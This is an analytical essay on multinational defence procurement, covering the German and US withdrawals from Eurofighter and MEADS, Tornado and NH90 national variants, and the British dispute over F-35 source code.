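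Whether Germany was trapped depends on whose wishes count. Rühe and most of the public had wanted to stop, and Germany paid far more than he had promised. Its air force and industry got an aircraft they had wanted. All four countries got cheaper options, perhaps because Rühe had threatened to leave. In 2025, Germany ordered another 20 aircraft, according to Eurofighter's *Programme News & Features* (2025). This suggests that the aircraft remained useful, but by then Russia had invaded Ukraine, which nobody in 1992 could have counted on as a reason to need it.

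Germany did manage to leave one part of the program. In 1991 or 1992, it withdrew from the joint system that protects the aircraft against missiles, hoping to save money with a simpler one. Barrie reports that the German air force later became interested in the joint system's towed decoy. Jeziorski reports that the defense ministry then wanted to buy the whole system, although German companies no longer had any part in making it. Dasa feared that Germany would lose its expertise in electronic warfare as a result. In July 1992, John Home Robertson, a Scottish member of parliament, had asked Rifkind whether Germany might leave the entire fighter program and later buy the aircraft from the others at a higher price. Rifkind replied that he could not rule it out.

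## When the largest payer withdraws: the United States and MEADS

Germany owed a third of the cost of developing Eurofighter, and Britain claimed that the other partners could finish the aircraft without Germany. The Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) depended much more heavily on the United States, which paid more than half of its development cost. Germany and Italy paid the rest. In February 2011, the US government announced that it would pay what it had promised for development but would not buy the system. Germany spent the next decade trying to turn the results into a weapon of its own, then shelved the plan, largely because of the cost.

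### A mobile successor to Patriot

MEADS was the planned replacement for Patriot, an American system of radars and ground-launched missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* notes that the first Patriot battalion entered service in 1982. The Army designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but reported using it against a ballistic missile in January 1991. A Patriot battery can fire its interceptors in only one direction, so defending a place from all sides takes a lot of equipment and soldiers. MEADS had radars that covered 360 degrees and a launcher that fired almost straight up.

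MEADS also had to be easier to move. The US Department of Defense's acquisition report *PATRIOT/MEADS CAP* (2011) lists the requirements. The main equipment had to fit into a C-130 transport aircraft and, ideally, keep up with an army corps advancing 400 kilometers a day. A network standard called "plug and fight" would let each country connect other radars and launchers that met it. This probably made the requirement easier to agree on, because the partners did not all have to use the same equipment.

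The program grew out of an American plan to replace the older Hawk missile and became multinational in 1995, according to CSIS's *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS)*. Lockheed Martin and the German and Italian branches of the European company MBDA received the main development contract in 2004. Geneva Global Defence's *Next-Generation Air Defense* (2011) gives the cost shares as 58 percent for the United States, 25 percent for Germany and 17 percent for Italy.

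The United States needed MEADS less than Germany and Italy did. The US Army planned to equip 16 battalions by 2030, mainly to protect troops on the move, but it already had a large Patriot force and several other missile defenses. Germany also had Patriot, but expected MEADS to be the basis of its future air defense. Italy wanted to replace the even older Nike Hercules. If MEADS failed, the United States could keep upgrading a system that it controlled and its own industry built. Germany could buy the same upgrades, but would still depend on American decisions.

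As early as 1998, *Defense Acquisition*, a report by the congressional audit agency GAO, found that the Pentagon's missile defense organization had budgeted nothing for MEADS after fiscal year 1999, though it would need $1.8 billion for its share of development and another $10.1 billion to equip eight battalions. American and European participants told the auditors that the United States might come to be seen as an unreliable partner. Contractors were also struggling to use existing American technology, because transfers were slow and the US government was reluctant to share some of it.

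### The decision of February 2011

The companies passed the review of their detailed design in August 2010, and the three governments then had to decide whether to continue. The program's international agency proposed extending development by about 30 months. Production, which the partners had first planned for 2007 and then for 2014, would begin no earlier than 2018.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) Fact Sheet* (2011) sets out what the extension would have meant for the American budget:

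| American spending on MEADS | $ million |
|---|---|
| Already paid in the current development phase | about 1,500 |
| Still to pay under the development MoU | about 804 |
| Extra cost of completing development, 2012–2017 | at least 974 |
| American certification, testing and integration | about 800 |

So the United States would have had to spend almost $2.6 billion more before buying any equipment, and the Pentagon's independent cost office thought finishing development would cost more than the agency estimated. Because MEADS was so late, the Army would also have had to modernize Patriot while paying for its replacement.

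The Pentagon considered ending the program at once, completing it with extra money, or spending only what the MoU required. It chose to spend the remaining $804 million on prototypes, limited integration and flight tests. The Army's budget director said the money saved after 2013 would go to upgrading Patriot and the smaller Stinger missile, SpaceNews reported.

Termination costs were an important reason the United States did not leave MEADS immediately. Ahern (2011), a Pentagon acquisition official, told a House subcommittee in *Ballistic Missile Defense Program Progress* that the program's record might ordinarily have made it a candidate for cancellation. But the United States expected to owe the costs of terminating the contract unless all three partners agreed to end it. The Pentagon's comptroller, Robert Hale, said that the United States would let the program "run out" to avoid any such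 liability, according to Defense Daily's *DoD To Let MEADS Program 'Run Out,' Budget Official Says*. Germany had faced a similar problem with Eurofighter, where leaving cost more if the other partners wanted to continue.

The Pentagon's cost argument was strong. Its claim that existing systems could provide some of the same coverage was less convincing, since one of its examples was JLENS, a radar program it had just scaled back. The Pentagon also criticized the management and engineering of MEADS, but the technology itself seems to have been in better condition. Before the design review, Malenic reported in *MEADS Technologies 'Fully Mature' Leading To Key Review, GAO Says* that congressional auditors considered all five critical technologies fully mature.

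### The fight over the last payment

Many members of Congress did not want to pay for a weapon the Army would never use. Congress approved money for 2012 but said it would be the last installment. It withheld three quarters of the money until the Pentagon submitted a plan, and told the Pentagon to negotiate either an end to the program or a smaller version that could be completed with this money. Germany and Italy did not agree to a smaller version.

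The Pentagon's plan, delivered in April 2012, put the cost of withdrawing at $348 million. SpaceNews reported that completing the work would cost $400.9 million in 2013. Withdrawing would therefore save only about $53 million, and the United States would lose the final tests and the archive of technical data. The Pentagon wanted Congress to fund the remaining work, so it had a reason to estimate the cost of withdrawal high. But the partners could also have disputed the withdrawal bill and asked for more.

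The House Armed Services Committee still proposed to stop the funding. Inside Defense reported that it asked the Pentagon to remind both partners that only Congress could promise American taxpayers' money. For the partners, this was a serious weakness in the MoU, because the Pentagon had accepted a share of a $4 billion program but Congress decided every year whether to provide the money.

By mid-2012, three of the four responsible committees had rejected the request. The Italian defense minister, Giampaolo Di Paola, asked his American counterpart, Leon Panetta, to intervene with the fourth. Ernst-Reinhard Beck, a member of the German parliament, warned American lawmakers that they risked wasting hundreds of millions of euros already invested, according to a Reuters report republished by the Atlantic Council. Officials from the three countries signed a letter of intent to keep collaborating,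 but the letter included no promise of American money (Atlantic Council's *US, Germany, Italy Sign Agreement on MEADS Development*).

In January 2013, the German and Italian defense ministries (2013) told Panetta more explicitly that they would have to treat nonpayment as a unilateral withdrawal. They expected formal notice, American funding until the withdrawal took effect, and payment of all the termination costs it caused. They first estimated the damage to their own countries at more than $400 million, including development work that could no longer take place. They also said the program had been on schedule and within budget for over four years. This is hard to reconcile with the agency's 2010 request for another 30 months, unless the ministries were counting only the work in the revised plans.

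Congress eventually funded the last year of MEADS. Shalal-Esa reported in March 2013, in *Stop-gap spending measure funds MEADS missile defense*, that Lockheed Martin and US officials had persuaded the appropriations committees, which provide the money. CSIS puts the sum at $381 million, 5 percent less than the Pentagon had requested. The warnings from Germany and Italy may have helped, but lawmakers also knew that refusing would save little.

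### What Germany and Italy received

The money paid for progress. In November 2011, a MEADS launcher fired a missile at a simulated target behind it. A year later, the system hit a target in a test of its all-round coverage. The US Department of Defense's *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (Patriot/MEADS CAP)* (2014) describes the final demonstration on November 6, 2013, when MEADS simultaneously intercepted an aircraft target and a ballistic missile coming from opposite directions. German soldiers had operated the system in a NATO exercise that summer.

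These tests showed that the main parts worked together, but MEADS was not ready for production. The companies were still archiving its drawings, specifications and design documents, with final delivery due in early 2015. Germany also received prototypes. The German government's reply to questions in parliament, *Rüstungspolitische Sachstandsermittlung zum Taktischen Luftverteidigungssystem* (2019), says that Germany had the complete development results and had spent about €1.3 billion. That included its share of the joint program, taxes and storage for the prototypes, and part of the work on a German missile.

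Even with a complete set of results, Germany depended on the United States. The United States kept control of its encryption and communications equipment, a radar component called the exciter, and the PAC-3 MSE, the interceptor missile that MEADS fired. As American participation wound down, Germany, which had helped develop the system, had to request support for these parts through Foreign Military Sales, the US government's channel for selling weapons to other states.

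### Why the others did not finish it together

Hale said in 2011 that Germany and Italy might continue without the United States (Stewart and Shalal-Esa, 2011, *Pentagon to stop funding a U.S.-European missile defense program*). But Germany was unwilling to pursue a project worth billions without its American partner. DefenceTalk's *Germany drops out of MEADS, looks to future SAM program* reports that Germany decided to complete development and keep the results but not buy MEADS.

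The cost shares help explain this decision. If $974 million was 58 percent of the extra cost of completing development, the total was about $1.7 billion. Suppose Germany and Italy had divided the whole sum in the same proportions as before:

| Extra cost of completing development | With the United States | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | $420 million | $1,000 million |
| Italy | $285 million | $680 million |

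Each bill would have been 2.4 times as large. The two countries might have saved some money by dropping American requirements, but they would also have had to replace or buy American work.

Losing the American order would have mattered even more in production. The Army had planned 16 battalions, each with several batteries. Germany later planned to buy eight fire-control radars, enough for four batteries of the American design. The cost of setting up factories, training technicians and designing upgrades does not fall in proportion to the size of the order, so a small group of users pays more for each radar and more to keep it up to date for 30 years.

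The United States could honor the MoU and still remove most of the reason for building MEADS, because the agreement covered development and did not oblige anyone to buy the finished system. A stricter withdrawal clause might have secured more money for Germany and Italy, but it could not easily have replaced the largest customer. The European fighter could survive France's exit because four countries still wanted the aircraft and could build it with their own companies. France would have paid about a quarter of the cost, so the others would have had to pay about a third more.

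### Germany tries to build on MEADS

Germany wanted to use the MEADS results in a national air defense system called TLVS (*Taktisches Luftverteidigungssystem*, or tactical air defense system). Its armed forces compared three proposals based on MEADS and two based on Patriot, and in June 2015 they chose a MEADS design that was to replace Patriot by 2025 (AIN's *Germany Selects MEADS Air Defense System* (2015)). The government valued the design's all-round coverage and wanted control over the system. Germany would lead TLVS and the United States would supply parts, while a new version of Patriot would have reversed those roles.

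German control still had limits. The government admitted in 2019 that it could not say how much control it would have until it had finished negotiating with the United States over the PAC-3 MSE and other items. But it expected considerably more than with Patriot, because it had full access to the MEADS design. This was probably reasonable, since Germany could understand and change most of the system, even if it needed American permission for some important parts.

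The larger problem was turning prototypes into a weapon at an acceptable price. In 2015, officials estimated the cost at about €4 billion, but later estimates were higher. The government attributed part of the increase to its demand for a complete, working system at a fixed price, which left more of the risk with the companies. MBDA and Lockheed Martin were the only bidders. By 2019, expected entry into service had moved to about 2027, and the government noted that development of TLVS would begin only when it signed a contract.

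It never reached that point. In March 2021, the German defense ministry prioritized drone defense and keeping Patriot usable until 2030, according to Defense News' *Germany shelves new anti-missile weapon and turns to drone defense* (2021). The Patriot upgrades would not provide all-round coverage, which was still required. In December, the ministry reported that it had suspended the procurement of TLVS, that the system could not be available before 2031, and that its high cost made it doubtful (BMVg, 2021). Grosswald's *German Tactical Air Defense System (TLVS) Canceled* treats the suspension as a cancellation, but the ministry had left the decision to the next budget.

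The American exit was one of several reasons TLVS failed. Drones had become a more urgent threat, the defense budget was too small for everything the ministry wanted, and Germany had chosen demanding contract terms. But with a large American order, Germany would have had other buyers to share the costs and might not have needed a separate national program.

The missiles fared better than the radars and launchers. The United States had developed the PAC-3 MSE to meet the MEADS requirement, but could also fire it from Patriot. It made the missile a separate program and approved initial production in March 2014. By 2019, Germany was buying it for its own Patriots. The other missile planned for TLVS was a ground-launched version of the German IRIS-T, and Germany later turned to the IRIS-T SLM, an air defense system built around that missile. Both missiles were useful without the rest of MEADS,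 and each had a national manufacturer and a government willing to keep paying for it.

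## National variants in Tornado and NH90

Partners that want different weapons can sometimes avoid both giving in and leaving by agreeing on a common core and letting each state alter its own copies, usually at its own expense. These altered versions are called national variants. Britain's fighter version of the Tornado, a strike aircraft it built with West Germany and Italy, helped keep that program together. The NH90, a European military helicopter, had so many variants that they became one of its main problems, and Norway and Australia gave up their fleets.

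### What a variant solves and what it costs

A variant makes a joint product more valuable to one partner without forcing the others to change theirs. The state in the earlier example would gain 2 by building its own fighter but only 1 by staying in the joint program, where it pays 5 for an aircraft worth 6 to it. If it can spend another 2 on a variant worth 10 to it, it gains 3 and stays, and its partners keep its contribution of 5 to the common core.

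This leaves out some later costs of a variant. New equipment changes an aircraft's weight, power supply and software, so engineers have to test each configuration and safety authorities have to certify it. A helicopter offered with a choice of two cabin layouts, two radars, two sets of radios and three electronic warfare systems could come in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 configurations. Customers won't order all of them, but each customer that chooses differently adds one that somebody has to support for decades.

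As an illustration, suppose an upgrade for a fleet of 600 helicopters costs 100 to design and another 20 to test and certify on each configuration:

| Configurations | Design | Testing and certification | Total | Per helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.33 |
| 23 | 100 | 460 | 560 | 0.93 |

The cost per helicopter of testing an upgrade is highest for small fleets. A state with 150 helicopters in its own configuration pays 0.13 for each, while a state with 15 pays 1.33.

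Variants also make spare parts more expensive. If parts fail independently, the number of failures usually varies by about the square root of the average. A fleet that averages 16 failures before new parts arrive might therefore keep 16 + 2 × 4 = 24 spares. If the same fleet is split into four equal groups with incompatible parts, each group averages 4 failures and needs 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 spares, for a total of 32, which is a third more for the same number of aircraft.

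### How the Tornado partners settled on one strike aircraft

In 1967 and 1968, Britain lost two planned strike aircraft when France left a joint project and the British government canceled an order for American F-111s. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands were meanwhile looking to replace their F-104 fighters. The six countries began working together in 1968, but only Britain, West Germany and Italy stayed to develop the Tornado.

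The Royal Air Force Historical Society's *The Birth of Tornado* (2002) records a seminar at which officials, engineers and pilots recalled the program. Anthony Bennell, a former official, said that Belgium and Canada withdrew in July 1968, when the others signed the first memorandum of understanding. William Stewart, who directed the project for the British government, said that they left at the end of that year and that the Dutch left in May 1969. Neither explained why the three left. Cost is a likely reason, since the air chiefs of the F-104 countries had rejected a draft requirement in October 1967 as too complex and too expensive. Leaving was also easy, because the first memorandum covered only studies. The program later included checkpoints at which a state could withdraw without paying compensation.

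The remaining partners still wanted different aircraft. Britain needed to attack distant targets with conventional and nuclear weapons, while West Germany wanted only the nuclear capability. The German air force wanted one engine and one seat, and the RAF wanted two of each. In September 1968, officials priced several options so each country could see how much the other's special demands would add to its own costs.

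The British manufacturer BAC had a study showing that two engines were more cost-effective than one, largely because the aircraft could survive an engine failure. Its German partner, MBB, accepted this within weeks. Agreement on the second seat took another year. At first, the companies planned a single-seater and a two-seater of equal fuselage length, with a fuel tank replacing the second seat in the single-seater. BAC then used a cockpit mock-up to convince the Germans that one person could not handle the work. In March 1970, all three countries accepted the two-seater, which made a German variant unnecessary.

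Britain compromised on range. Its canceled TSR2 bomber was supposed to reach targets 1,000 miles away, and its joint aircraft with France was supposed to reach targets 600 miles away. For the Tornado, the RAF accepted 400 miles with external fuel tanks. In October 1968, the chief of the air staff worried that Britain was sacrificing too much performance for collaboration. The partners negotiated the number of engines, the crew size and the range instead of using variants to avoid these decisions.

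The three countries did allow differences in electronics and weapons. Britain and Italy chose one stores management system, the equipment that selects and releases bombs and missiles, and West Germany chose another. A British minister told Parliament that Britain would have paid about £2 million less if all three had bought the same one (Hansard (1978)), a saving of only about £9,000 for each of the 220 strike aircraft it planned to buy. The practical harm may have been greater. The minister said both systems would work with the three countries' existing weapons, but Peter Hearne, who worked on the British electronics, told the seminar that the split may have helped destroy much of the air forces' ability to support each other's aircraft.

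### Britain's fighter version

Britain also wanted the Tornado as a long-range fighter, mainly to intercept Soviet bombers over the North Sea. Hansard's *Multi-Role Combat Aircraft* dates the first studies of this air defence variant to 1969, before the partners had settled the design of the strike aircraft. When a member of parliament asked in January 1976 why Britain needed a version its partners had rejected, the minister William Rodgers replied that defending an island was different. Britain's Phantom fighters were also older than West Germany's, which would last about another ten years (Hansard (1976)).

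Britain authorized full development that year. Rodgers said the variant was cheaper than any alternative (Hansard 1976), but he was reluctant to publish the review behind this claim. He also warned that canceling the variant might end the whole program. He was defending his own policy, but the danger was real because the fighter made up a fifth of all planned Tornados.

| Planned Tornado orders | Britain | West Germany | Italy |
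|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 300 | 550 | 200 |
| 1969 | 385 | 600 | 200 |
| 1970 | 385 | 420 | 100 |
| 1972 | 385 | 324 | 100 |

Stewart thought Britain had understated its needs until it added the fighter variant, and that West Germany had overstated its own. Since orders determined each country's influence, Britain had to accept a headquarters in Munich. Britain eventually ordered 385 aircraft, including 165 fighters. Without the fighters, its share of the orders would have been 34 percent instead of 48 percent. The partners also benefited from the fighters, because each major part of the airframe came from a single country. Italian factories made wings and German ones made center fuselages for fighters their own air forces had not ordered.

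*Panavia Tornado*, an enthusiast website, estimates that the two versions shared about 80 percent of their parts. According to Holloman Air Force Base's *German Air Force Tornado*, the versions had similar airframes and the same engines, but different radars, electronics software and weapons. The fighter needed a longer fuselage to carry four air-to-air missiles partly sunk into its underside.

Only a minority of the parts differed, but they had a large effect on the price. In 1978, the ministry expected to pay £9.4 million for a fighter and £7.9 million for a strike aircraft, a difference of 19 percent. By 1983, the estimates were £16.8 million and £13 million (Hansard, 1983), or 29 percent apart. Across 165 aircraft, the £3.8 million gap came to £627 million. Britain also had to develop the variant, but the ministry did not publish development costs. Britain expected to pay about 47 percent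 of the cost of the joint program, almost exactly its share of the orders.

The fighter entered service in 1985. Keeping it a separate variant protected West Germany and Italy from delays caused by its Foxhunter radar, because the strike aircraft had a different radar of American design. The fighter was useful enough that Saudi Arabia bought some and Italy later flew it too. But it was less suited to close combat, and Britain was already negotiating over the European fighter before the first Tornado fighter reached a squadron.

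Anthony Skingsley, who had commanded seven squadrons of the strike version, told the seminar that crews loved the aircraft and that it had finally let the RAF attack at night and in bad weather. He had been involved in the program since the late 1960s, so he was hardly impartial. But Britain got the capability it had wanted since the war, and its partners accepted two engines and two seats in return for a shorter range.

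### How the NH90 acquired 23 versions

The NH90 also started with two versions of one design. One carries troops, and the other, for navies, has a search radar, a sonar that it lowers into the water, and a naval combat system. Companies from France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands founded NHIndustries in 1992 to develop and build the helicopter. According to the online encyclopedia article *NHIndustries NH90*, the two versions have about 75 percent in common, nearly as much as the two Tornados.

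But customers also wanted changes within each version. Janes counts 597 helicopters under contract and describes differences ranging from seat layouts to sensors and weapons. According to Defense Industry Daily's *NH90*, at least six countries chose the same electronic warfare system, while Sweden and Norway each chose another.

By September 2015, the NH90 had 23 variants for 13 countries. Rear Admiral Terry Dalton, the head of Australia's military helicopters, complained about this at a conference in London. "You just can't afford to make every customer happy," FlightGlobal quotes him as saying. He had waited for some European parts three times as long as promised. NHIndustries still advertises two versions, which is correct for the basic designs, but an engineer needs more detail to know which parts or software a particular helicopter needs. The average is only 26 helicopters per variant,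 whereas Britain ordered 165 of the Tornado's fighter version alone.

Australian Aviation (2014) attributed the trouble to the multinational system and not necessarily to the manufacturers. National interests competed for development money, and the design never stayed stable for long. This is plausible, but Australia's experience suggests that variants were only part of the problem.

### Australia retires its fleet

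Australia ordered 12 NH90s in 2005 and 34 more in 2006. The defence department had first recommended the American Black Hawk, but the government preferred the European helicopter for strategic reasons and because it could carry troops from ships. The department wanted a proven design, but neither helicopter was proven yet.

By 2014, Australia had received 27 helicopters, and the program was about four years late. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Multi-Role Helicopter Program*, the military had to accept the helicopters in three successive equipment standards, with three software versions. The first 13 had to go back for refitting. Engineers were still redesigning the gun mount, cabin seats and cargo hook, and neither the army nor the navy had met any of its operational milestones. Australia kept its old Black Hawks flying, which cost a further 311 million Australian dollars.

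The auditors mostly blamed Australia's own decisions between 2002 and 2006. The department had not defined its requirements properly or examined how mature the design was. The contract omitted many important requirements, so Australia had no remedy under it when the helicopters did not meet them. In 2013, Australia settled its damages claim in return for better support, new seats and a 47th helicopter.

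Australia's NH90 was based on the German army's version and used the electronic warfare system that most other customers had chosen, so it was not especially different from the rest. An unfinished common design and a poor contract probably did more harm than Australia's own modifications. Other countries' variants may still have added to the problems by taking up engineers' time and making parts harder to supply, though the auditors did not measure this.

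Australia had planned to fly the helicopters until 2040, but despite the settlement, the navy stopped in May 2022 and the army in 2023. The Australian National Audit Office's *Project Data Summary Sheet* (2024) records that performance problems reversed some milestones the military had already declared. In January 2023, the government announced it would buy 40 new Black Hawks for the army. By June 2023, Australia had spent nearly 3.6 billion Australian dollars acquiring the fleet it was replacing. Nobody bought the complete aircraft, so Australia sold major components to other operators, according to the article *MRH 90 Taipan*.

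### Norway returns its helicopters

Norway signed its NH90 contract in 2001 and expected all its helicopters by the end of 2008. When it terminated the contract in June 2022, it had received only eight in a fully operational configuration. The Norwegian Armed Forces needed 3,900 flight hours a year but had averaged about 700, or 18 percent of that. A review that spring concluded that even with much more money, the NH90 would not meet Norway's needs.

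Norway first asked for about €500 million, roughly what it had paid. HeliOps' *Norway and NHI reach NH90 out of court settlement* reports that NHIndustries called the claims "legally groundless" and sought damages of its own. The company also argued that Norway had used some of the helicopters for years, according to EurAsian Times. Reuters' *Norway reaches settlement with Airbus-led NHIndustries in NH90 helicopter case* (2025) reports that Norway later increased its claim to €2.86 billion.

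Norway and NHIndustries settled on November 3, 2025, a week before the trial was due to begin. NHIndustries agreed to pay €305 million, on top of about €70 million that Norway had already received from bank guarantees, and took back the helicopters, spare parts and tools (Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Settlement concerning the Norwegian NH90-program* (2025)). The total of about €375 million was 13 percent of the final claim but about three quarters of what Norway had paid. Norway had also waited two decades for a usable fleet and still had to buy six American Seahawks. The settlement ended all the disputes without a court ruling on who was responsible.

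NHIndustries also benefited, because it could use the returned equipment to supply other operators. Their need for parts shows that the NH90 is still in use, but also that parts are scarce. The company reports more than 460,000 flight hours by 18 operators in 14 countries (NHIndustries), and it won at least one new order despite the helicopter's well-known problems. This doesn't prove that the operators are satisfied, since a country may keep a disappointing helicopter because replacing it costs too much. The NH90 received some praise even in Australia, where the navy reported impressive handling during ship trials in 2012 and Dalton called it "a great helicopter to fly".

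### Why variants helped the Tornado more

Published estimates of the percentage of common parts are nearly the same for the two aircraft, so that percentage does not explain the different outcomes. The Tornado's major variant had a large order, so Britain could afford its own radar, software and testing. A country with a small fleet of NH90s had to spread such costs over far fewer aircraft. The Tornado's three partners could also keep track of each other's changes more easily than the NH90's 13 customers could.

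The programs also differed in timing. Britain authorized full development of its fighter in 1976, when six prototypes of the strike aircraft were already flying, so its engineers were modifying a design that largely worked. Norway and Australia ordered their helicopters while the NH90 was still in development, so NHIndustries had to finish the common design and adapt it for customers at the same time. A fault in the common design could then require corrections in many configurations.

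A joint company ran each program, but control over the Tornado was probably tighter. The three governments made Panavia, the manufacturers' joint company, responsible for the aircraft's configuration and for almost all contracts. A joint panel reviewed the equipment, and for major items the process took at least 30 weeks. Alan Thornber, then Panavia's director of procurement, admitted that this delayed development. But it also meant that a government that wanted something different had to justify it to the states sharing the cost.

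The NH90's European partners had a common agency too, but export customers negotiated their own contracts. NHIndustries could win an order by agreeing to another version, even if supporting that version later made upgrades and parts more expensive for existing customers. The company eventually offered new customers a standard configuration based on the one it was developing for Qatar, as Shephard Media's *NHI looks to standardise NH90 programme* reports. By then it had delivered 200 helicopters and still had to support every version.

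## Who controls the software: the F-35 partners and the source code

NHIndustries sold so many versions of the NH90 that supplying parts and upgrades became a serious problem. The United States has largely avoided this with the F-35, a stealth fighter also called the Joint Strike Fighter. The aircraft comes in three versions, but the United States controls the software centrally. Eight other states helped pay to develop the aircraft. Some, above all Britain, wanted to be able to alter the software themselves and threatened in 2006 to leave the program over it.

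### One leader and eight paying partners

The American company Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and the Pentagon's Joint Program Office manages the program. The partners joined in tiers based on their contributions to development. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* puts Britain in the first tier with the United States, for contributing $2 billion. Italy ($1 billion) and the Netherlands ($800 million) were in the second. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey were in the third and paid between $125 million and $175 million each. Britain provided 44 percent of the partners' combined $4.5 billion.

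Planned orders gave the United States even more influence. Graham Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported in 2006 that the eight partners intended to buy 710 of more than 3,000 planned aircraft. Britain expected to buy about 150, at most 5 percent of the total.

Britain's early investment brought it work and some influence. Sophy Antrobus, a researcher at King's College London, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee in October 2025 that about 15 percent of F-35 production takes place in Britain. She added that Britain's first-tier status had ended with the development phase but still helped its standing, according to the hearing record, *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025). Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the think tank RUSI, was less positive, noting that Britain had planned to buy 138 aircraft and had bought only 48. Australia, which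 had contributed less than a tenth as much to development, had 72 and was competing with Britain to be the preferred partner.

### Five levels of control

The F-35 depends heavily on its software. Antrobus cited about 9 million lines of code, compared with 2 million for the older F-22, though she warned that she might have the numbers wrong. In Teal Group's *U.S. to Withhold F-35 Fighter Software Code*, the analyst Joel Johnson says the source code controls everything from weapons to radar to how the aircraft flies.

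Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler translates it into the 0s and 1s that the aircraft's processors run, and a state that has only the translated version can use the program but cannot easily change it. To fire a new missile, for example, the aircraft has to identify it, give it a target and release it safely, and the software has to handle each of these steps. Mission data are separate files that tell the software how to recognize threats such as enemy radars, and a state can change them without the source code. Control over the aircraft therefore comes in degrees:

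| Level of control | What it allows a state to do | Who has it on the F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the system | Fly and fight when it chooses | Every operator, as long as it receives parts and support |
| 2. Change its mission data | Update the files that identify threats | Britain and Australia to a large extent, Italy and Norway less; most others rely on the United States |
| 3. Add national weapons or sensors | Fit equipment that the common aircraft lacks | Israel has unusual freedom; others need American cooperation, and Britain is still waiting for its own missiles |
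| 4. Alter the source code | Change how the aircraft works | The United States and Lockheed Martin |
| 5. Hold design leadership | Decide what the aircraft should be and how it develops | The United States, with Lockheed Martin |

The levels rank how much a state may change, not how secure its position is. A state could hold the source code and still have to ground its aircraft for lack of spare parts. Even the US government does not have all the rights it wants. Janes (2019) reported that a dispute with Lockheed Martin over the rights to nine algorithms had held up work on a simulator and contributed to a delay in the full-rate production decision.

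### The British ultimatum of 2006

On March 14, 2006, the British procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told the US Congress that Britain needed "operational sovereignty" over its F-35s, meaning the ability to use, maintain and upgrade them when it chose, without another state's consent. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reports that he refused to sign the memorandum of understanding for the production phase unless Britain got the information and technology this required. Rear Admiral Raydon Gates, the head of the Australian defense staff in Washington, also made guaranteed access a condition of Australia joining the next phase.

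British officers also worried about delay, because under American rules a British request for almost anything linked to American technology could take 20 days or more to approve, according to The Washington Times (2006). The newspaper also warned that without full access to the software, Britain's aircraft might be "switched off" without notice, a fear that became widespread only in 2025.

Tom Burbage, who ran the program at Lockheed Martin, thought the dispute was more emotional than factual. He said no partner's companies had found technology transfer an obstacle to their assigned tasks, though he admitted that licensing was cumbersome. This did not really answer Drayson, who was concerned about what the British armed forces could do with a finished aircraft decades later. Burbage also said that Britain would not receive its aircraft until 2014 and that the United States did not release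 technology so far in advance. The partners therefore had to rely on a promise when they signed the production agreement.

Burbage had a better argument from Britain's experience with the Harrier II, an American-designed attack aircraft. Britain had bought the design authority for it, meaning the right to approve changes, and had made more than 40 urgent upgrades. Warwick reports Burbage's claim that all but a handful were to help the aircraft work with American forces. The F-35 would do this from the start, so Britain might need far fewer upgrades of its own. But the remaining few could be the ones a country needs when it fights without the United States, and Britain did not plan to buy design authority for the F-35.

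The credibility of Drayson's threat depended on Britain's alternatives to the F-35. He said he had a "Plan B" but gave no details. Observers expected either a new carrier version of the Typhoon or the French Rafale. Neither was attractive, because the F-35 version Britain had chosen for its two new carriers needs no catapult. Britain switched to the catapult version in 2010 but had switched back by 2012. In December 2006, the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the ministry to put most of its effort and money into an alternative if the assurances did not arrive by the end of the year. Britain had spent £560 million on the F-35 by March of that year, Flight Daily News reported.

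### What the United States promised

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed in a joint statement on May 26, 2006, that Britain would retain operational sovereignty. Officials still had eight points to settle. On December 12, Drayson signed the MoU and said he had received the necessary assurances.

Most of the other partners were mainly concerned with work for their companies. According to FlightGlobal, Turkey was about to sign after negotiating a package worth $4.2 billion and hoped for another $1.5 billion, while Norway held out for a better offer. The last partners signed in February 2007.

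British descriptions of operational sovereignty have changed over the years:

| Date | Source | What Britain should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | Drayson's demand | Integrate, upgrade, operate and sustain the aircraft "without recourse to others" |
| May 2006 | Bush–Blair statement | Operate, upgrade, employ and maintain it, while both states protect sensitive technologies |
| December 2006 | British defense ministry | Control its essential aspects; integrate, operate, maintain, repair and upgrade it; certify it as safe to fly |
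| December 2025 | British defense ministry | Operate it when and where Britain chooses, and obtain "critical capabilities" located in Britain |

The condition that Britain should not need anyone else had disappeared by May 2006. *F-35 Aircraft* (Pollard, 2025), a short written answer by a defense minister, does not mention upgrading. The answer was only a summary, so the British right to upgrade may well survive in the agreement itself.

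None of these texts mentions source code, and a state can upgrade an aircraft by ordering the work from someone else. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts* reproduces what appears to be part of the MoU. Under this clause, each partner submits its national requirements, and the program can place contracts for needs that only one partner has. A state can therefore request its own upgrade, but the program's contracting officer still instructs industry.

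The MoU did not oblige Britain to buy any aircraft, so Drayson kept the right to leave. The government told the Defence Committee in its reply that it would watch American progress "very closely" before buying, DefenceTalk reported.

### The refusal of 2009 and the American case

In November 2009, Jon Schreiber, who handled the program's international affairs, told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* quotes him as saying "That includes everybody". He acknowledged that the decision was not popular. Wolf (2009), in *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes*, notes that Britain had threatened to drop its planned purchase over the issue. The British defense ministry said it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving what it would need later.

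In a 2010 presentation, *U.S. Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, the British researchers Moore, Young and colleagues argue that Britain had obtained access to the code in 2006 and that the United States reopened a settled question. The published wording of the joint statement does not support this. It promised that Britain would be able to upgrade the aircraft but left open how, which probably made it easier for both governments to agree. Britain had good reason to expect more than it received, but the refusal did not break any published promise.

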